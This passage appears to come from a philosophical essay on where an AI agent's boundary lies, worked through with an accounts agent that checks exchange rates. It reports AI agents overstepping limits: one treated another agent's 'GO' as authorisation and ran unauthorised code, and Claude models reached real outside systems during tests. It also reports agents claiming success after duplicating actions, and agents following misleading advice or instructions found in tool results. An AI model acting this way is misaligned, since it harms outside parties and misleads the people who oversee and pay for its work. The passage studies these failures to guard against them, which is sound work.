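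Li counts a duplicate even if the agent reverses it later, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". The agent's report may not mention the duplicate, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they duplicated something.

Each repeat of the exchange-rate query adds three cents to the firm's bill, though it leaves the rate unchanged. HTTP allows software to repeat any safe request automatically, because sending it twice has the same intended effect as sending it once. A scaffold that silently retries failed requests could therefore spend the firm's money without the model making another request.

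### Whether a result becomes the agent's belief

Once the number 1.08 is in the context, the agent will probably use it as readily as one it calculated itself. Adding the number to the context is no more an external effect than reasoning there is. But does the number become the agent's own belief?

Automatic endorsement, one of the trust and glue criteria, is supposed to help decide whether an outside resource counts as part of a thinker. Otto's trust in his notebook distinguishes it from other outside sources because people are usually more careful with what strangers tell them. The criterion is much less informative about a thinker that trusts almost anyone.

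*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agents trust advice from an unfamiliar source. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among dangerous websites, pick the best offer from second-hand listings that included a scam, or choose which of four proposed code changes to accept. Another model, which had the right answer, advised them at every step. In one version of the test, it was instructed to mislead them. The agents were told only that the advice was a suggestion from an external advisor.

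Without advice, each model solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. With bad advice, the success rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but 10 on the code tasks. There were 24 tasks, so the figures for individual models are rough, but every model did clearly worse with bad advice.

Language models seem to endorse what they read too readily for automatic endorsement to show what is part of them. If it did, there would be a strong case for counting the bad advice as part of the agent, since the advice was there at every step, the agent didn't have to fetch it, and the only criterion it clearly fails is past endorsement. But it would be absurd to say that a scammer's recommendation became the agent's own belief as soon as the agent read it.

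A defender of the criterion has a good reply, based on another of Robinson and colleagues' results. They asked the models to rate the advised action from −1, which works against the goal, to 1, which is ideal. Bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54, so the models could tell that the bad advice was harmful, at least when asked. Perhaps they followed it without endorsing it, like a customer who gives in to a pushy salesman while suspecting that the car is no good. If so, it is easier to get a model to follow advice than to endorse it.

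This may well describe what happened correctly, and under the criterion a scammer's advice would then not have to count as the agent's belief. But it also makes the criterion hard to use. If following a text doesn't show that an agent endorses it, then an agent that follows its own plan file may not endorse that either. An auditor would have to ask the agent what it thinks of each entry, and an agent that stops to evaluate an entry is no longer endorsing it automatically. The ratings also came from a separate question, and Robinson and colleagues think the models failed because they trusted the advisor and didn't evaluate the advice unless asked.

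Their remedy keeps the advice away from the part of the system that decides. One query works out which action the advisor recommends, a second rates where that action would lead, and a third asks what the model would do by itself. Neither the second nor the third sees the advisor's actual words. The harness then gives each possible action a score:

score = τ × (1 if the model would choose it unaided, otherwise 0) + λ × (1 if the advisor recommends it, otherwise 0)

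Here τ is an estimate of how good the model is at the task, and λ is the current level of trust in the advisor, which goes up or down with each rating. If the model and the advisor disagree, the agent follows whichever has the higher weight. Under bad advice, this weighting raised success by 36.4 points, compared with 18.1 for a simple warning that the advice might be manipulative. It also made the agents too suspicious of good advice, and they lost 17.2 points as a result.

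The accounts agent doesn't need anything so elaborate for an exchange rate, but it does need to keep track of where the number came from, so that it can report "the service gives 1.08" and the bookkeeper can check. Above all, it mustn't treat anything in a result as an instruction from the firm. If the service's answer included the words "correct the ledger to match", the agent would still have no permission to correct it.

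### Tests that reached real systems

Mistaking a message for permission has already had serious consequences. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in the July 2026 tests in which OpenAI's models broke out of isolation. An agent had reasoned, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and had correctly noted that its task didn't cover an outside company's systems. Then another agent posted the word "GO" with a made-up deadline of six minutes. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran code that nobody had authorised.

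In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the models were wrong from the start about where the limit was. Claude models got into real outside systems four times during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions said their surroundings were simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

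The models in these incidents were wrong about which machines their commands would reach. That was a factual mistake, whereas most disputes about the agent boundary can continue even when everyone knows all the facts. Nobody would count another organisation's computers as part of Claude. If everything had been inside the simulation, as the instructions implied, nothing the models did there would have affected outsiders. But a real computer stays real even if a prompt describes it as simulated, just as a tool labelled read-only may still be able to delete files.

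The false description partly excuses the models, much as a client is excused under HTTP when it can't know what a server does. The excuse weakens as evidence grows that the description is wrong, which makes Anthropic's finding about discounted evidence important. The excuse also reduces only the blame, because the effects on the outside systems were external whatever the models believed.

A smaller version of this could happen in the accounts job. Somebody might tell the agent that its exchange-rate service is a practice copy that charges nothing. If the service then returns an answer with a real invoice number, the agent should stop and ask.

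### The exchange-rate query in the accounts job

The agent caused the log entry, the lower quota and the charge in item 7 by choosing to send the query. All three are outside any plausible agent boundary, so the query breaks the do-nothing constraint unless the firm has allowed it.

As with searches of the invoice archive, the firm's request probably covers an ordinary lookup and the log entry it leaves. Spending even a tiny amount of money is different, because people don't usually expect a check that changes nothing to add to their bills. An access key stored on the computer isn't enough to show permission, since the firm may have bought it for the bookkeeper's use. The simplest solution is a budget, such as "you may spend up to one euro on exchange rates", enforced by a limit in the scaffold.

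Without such permission, the agent should first look for the rate on the invoices it is already checking. If the rate isn't there, the agent can list the entries it couldn't verify and tell the firm that verifying them would cost three cents. The firm can then decide whether to pay.

With permission, the agent should ask for all the dates it needs in one request, if the service allows that, and leave out customers' names and amounts. Any sensitive data it must send belongs in the body of the request because, as Reschke and colleagues note, web addresses are more likely to be logged. If a request times out, the agent should check the firm's usage record before retrying, or attach a key if the service accepts one. It should also report how many requests it made and what they cost, though the firm will still want to check this against the bill.

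If the service returns a wrong rate and the agent therefore reports an error that isn't there, the report is still the agent's, even though the provider supplied the bad number. The agent deserves more blame if it had a reason to doubt the number, such as an invoice from the same day showing a very different rate.
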